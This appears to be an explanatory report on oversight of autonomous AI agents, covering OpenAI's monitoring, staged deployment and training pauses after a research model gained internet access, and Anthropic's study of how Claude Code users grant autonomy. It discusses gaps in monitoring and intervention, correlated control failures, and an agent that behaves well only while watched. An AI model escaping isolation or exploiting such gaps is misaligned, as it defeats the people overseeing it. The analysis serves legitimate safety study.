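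To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It published no detection rate or count of false alarms, so this is only modest evidence. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra amount needed during development at 20%.

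Being able to stop a run helps only after somebody has noticed a problem and decided to act. When an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access on 20 September 2026, the monitoring system detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after two and a half hours. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 900 actions in that time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that now halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, or about four such actions, but the system doesn't shorten the time people take to decide.

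Using several controls protects best if they fail for different reasons. Three controls that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would let through 0.1% if their misses were unrelated, but 10% if they all missed the same actions.

### How people grant autonomy in practice

As users of Claude Code gain experience, they approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

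The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In about 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before taking an action. These questions could be an important safeguard, but the study doesn't show whether the agent asked them at the right moments.

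Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

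Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. This is plausible for its own staff, but a comparison with METR's time horizons adds little support. Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours half of the time. Under the delegation rule, a 50% success rate is enough only if a failure does no more harm than a success does good. Users who stop the agent after 45 minutes may do so because they would lose more from a failure than they would gain from a success.

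About 80% of the actions in the study came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action an agent takes, arguing that they would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so it benefits from looser rules, but its objection is reasonable. In later research, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and few people could read every command attentively for that long. Anthropic instead wants people to be able to watch the agent and intervene. That suits software, which is easy to test and restore, but in medicine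 or finance the damage may be done before anyone notices a problem.

### OpenAI's stages and pauses

AI companies also have to decide how far to trust their own unreleased models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

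During research, OpenAI trains its most advanced models without internet access and monitors all their output, because it can't yet rely on training alone to prevent harm. Scale is another reason for caution, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on these precautions. One research project used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, too many for anyone to inspect every action.

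During internal deployment, OpenAI's employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. At this stage, the company relies less on isolation and more on the model's behaviour, automatic filters and monitoring. Outside organisations also test the most capable models before a public release, and OpenAI investigates suspected misuse after it.

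OpenAI wrote these rules after a series of pauses. Earlier in 2026 it had suspended internal use of its long-running model, then restored limited access after building new tests and safeguards. In August it stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as reasons the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest category of cyber risk. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety work.

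Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But a month later, on 20 September, OpenAI's isolation failed again, although this time monitoring caught the failure quickly. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

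The pauses are good evidence that a leading company will accept delays when something goes wrong, but weaker evidence that it would have stopped without an incident. OpenAI also sets its own standard. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with high-risk capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and lets its leaders reject the advice of its internal safety group. A board committee oversees these decisions, but outsiders see little of the evidence behind them.

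### Should some long-running agents stay undeployed?

Some researchers think no set of stages is good enough. Anthropic cites Mitchell and colleagues (2025), who argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk rises with autonomy. Cohen and colleagues would ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents.

The delegation rule supports these positions on keeping people in charge where losses are large enough, though they seem excessive for an acne cream. If a failure loses a million times what a success gains, the agent has to succeed more than 99.9999% of the time. Confirming that would take about three million flawless runs. Nobody could collect that many for an agent that controls a power grid for weeks at a time.

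The alternative is graduated trust, which means starting an agent with narrow permissions and widening them as its record improves. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports this approach. Employees used the model under supervision, noticed failures that the existing tests had missed, and stopped using it until the company had improved the safeguards. If OpenAI had relied on its tests alone, it might have discovered the same failures only after a public release.

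Promoting an agent on its record works only if the early failures are survivable and the early record predicts what comes later. An agent that has only drafted repairs, even 1,000 good ones, has never had the chance to break a live payment system. Each promotion gives it powers that its record doesn't cover. An agent that behaved well only while people were checking would also build an excellent record, then misbehave once the checks stopped.

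Supporters of graduated trust can reply that people make mistakes too. If a person gets 2% of prescriptions wrong and an agent gets 1% wrong, and the errors are equally serious, requiring a person to prescribe harms more patients. This argument is strong when decisions are frequent and separate. It is weaker when copies of one model work in thousands of places, because they share the same weaknesses. If one copy misreads an unusual rash, a hundred others may well misread it in the same way, which is unlikely to happen with a hundred doctors.

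Rabanser and colleagues suggest that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system. They also warn that good reliability scores could become an excuse for early deployment if people treat them as sufficient.

Some long tasks become acceptable to delegate if their owners reorganise them so that a person can test the work before anyone depends on it. For example, an agent that moves a company's customer records can work on a copy for a week while the original stays in service. An agent that negotiates with suppliers or directs an attack has no copy to work on, so a clean record on short tasks is not enough reason to let it act alone for days.
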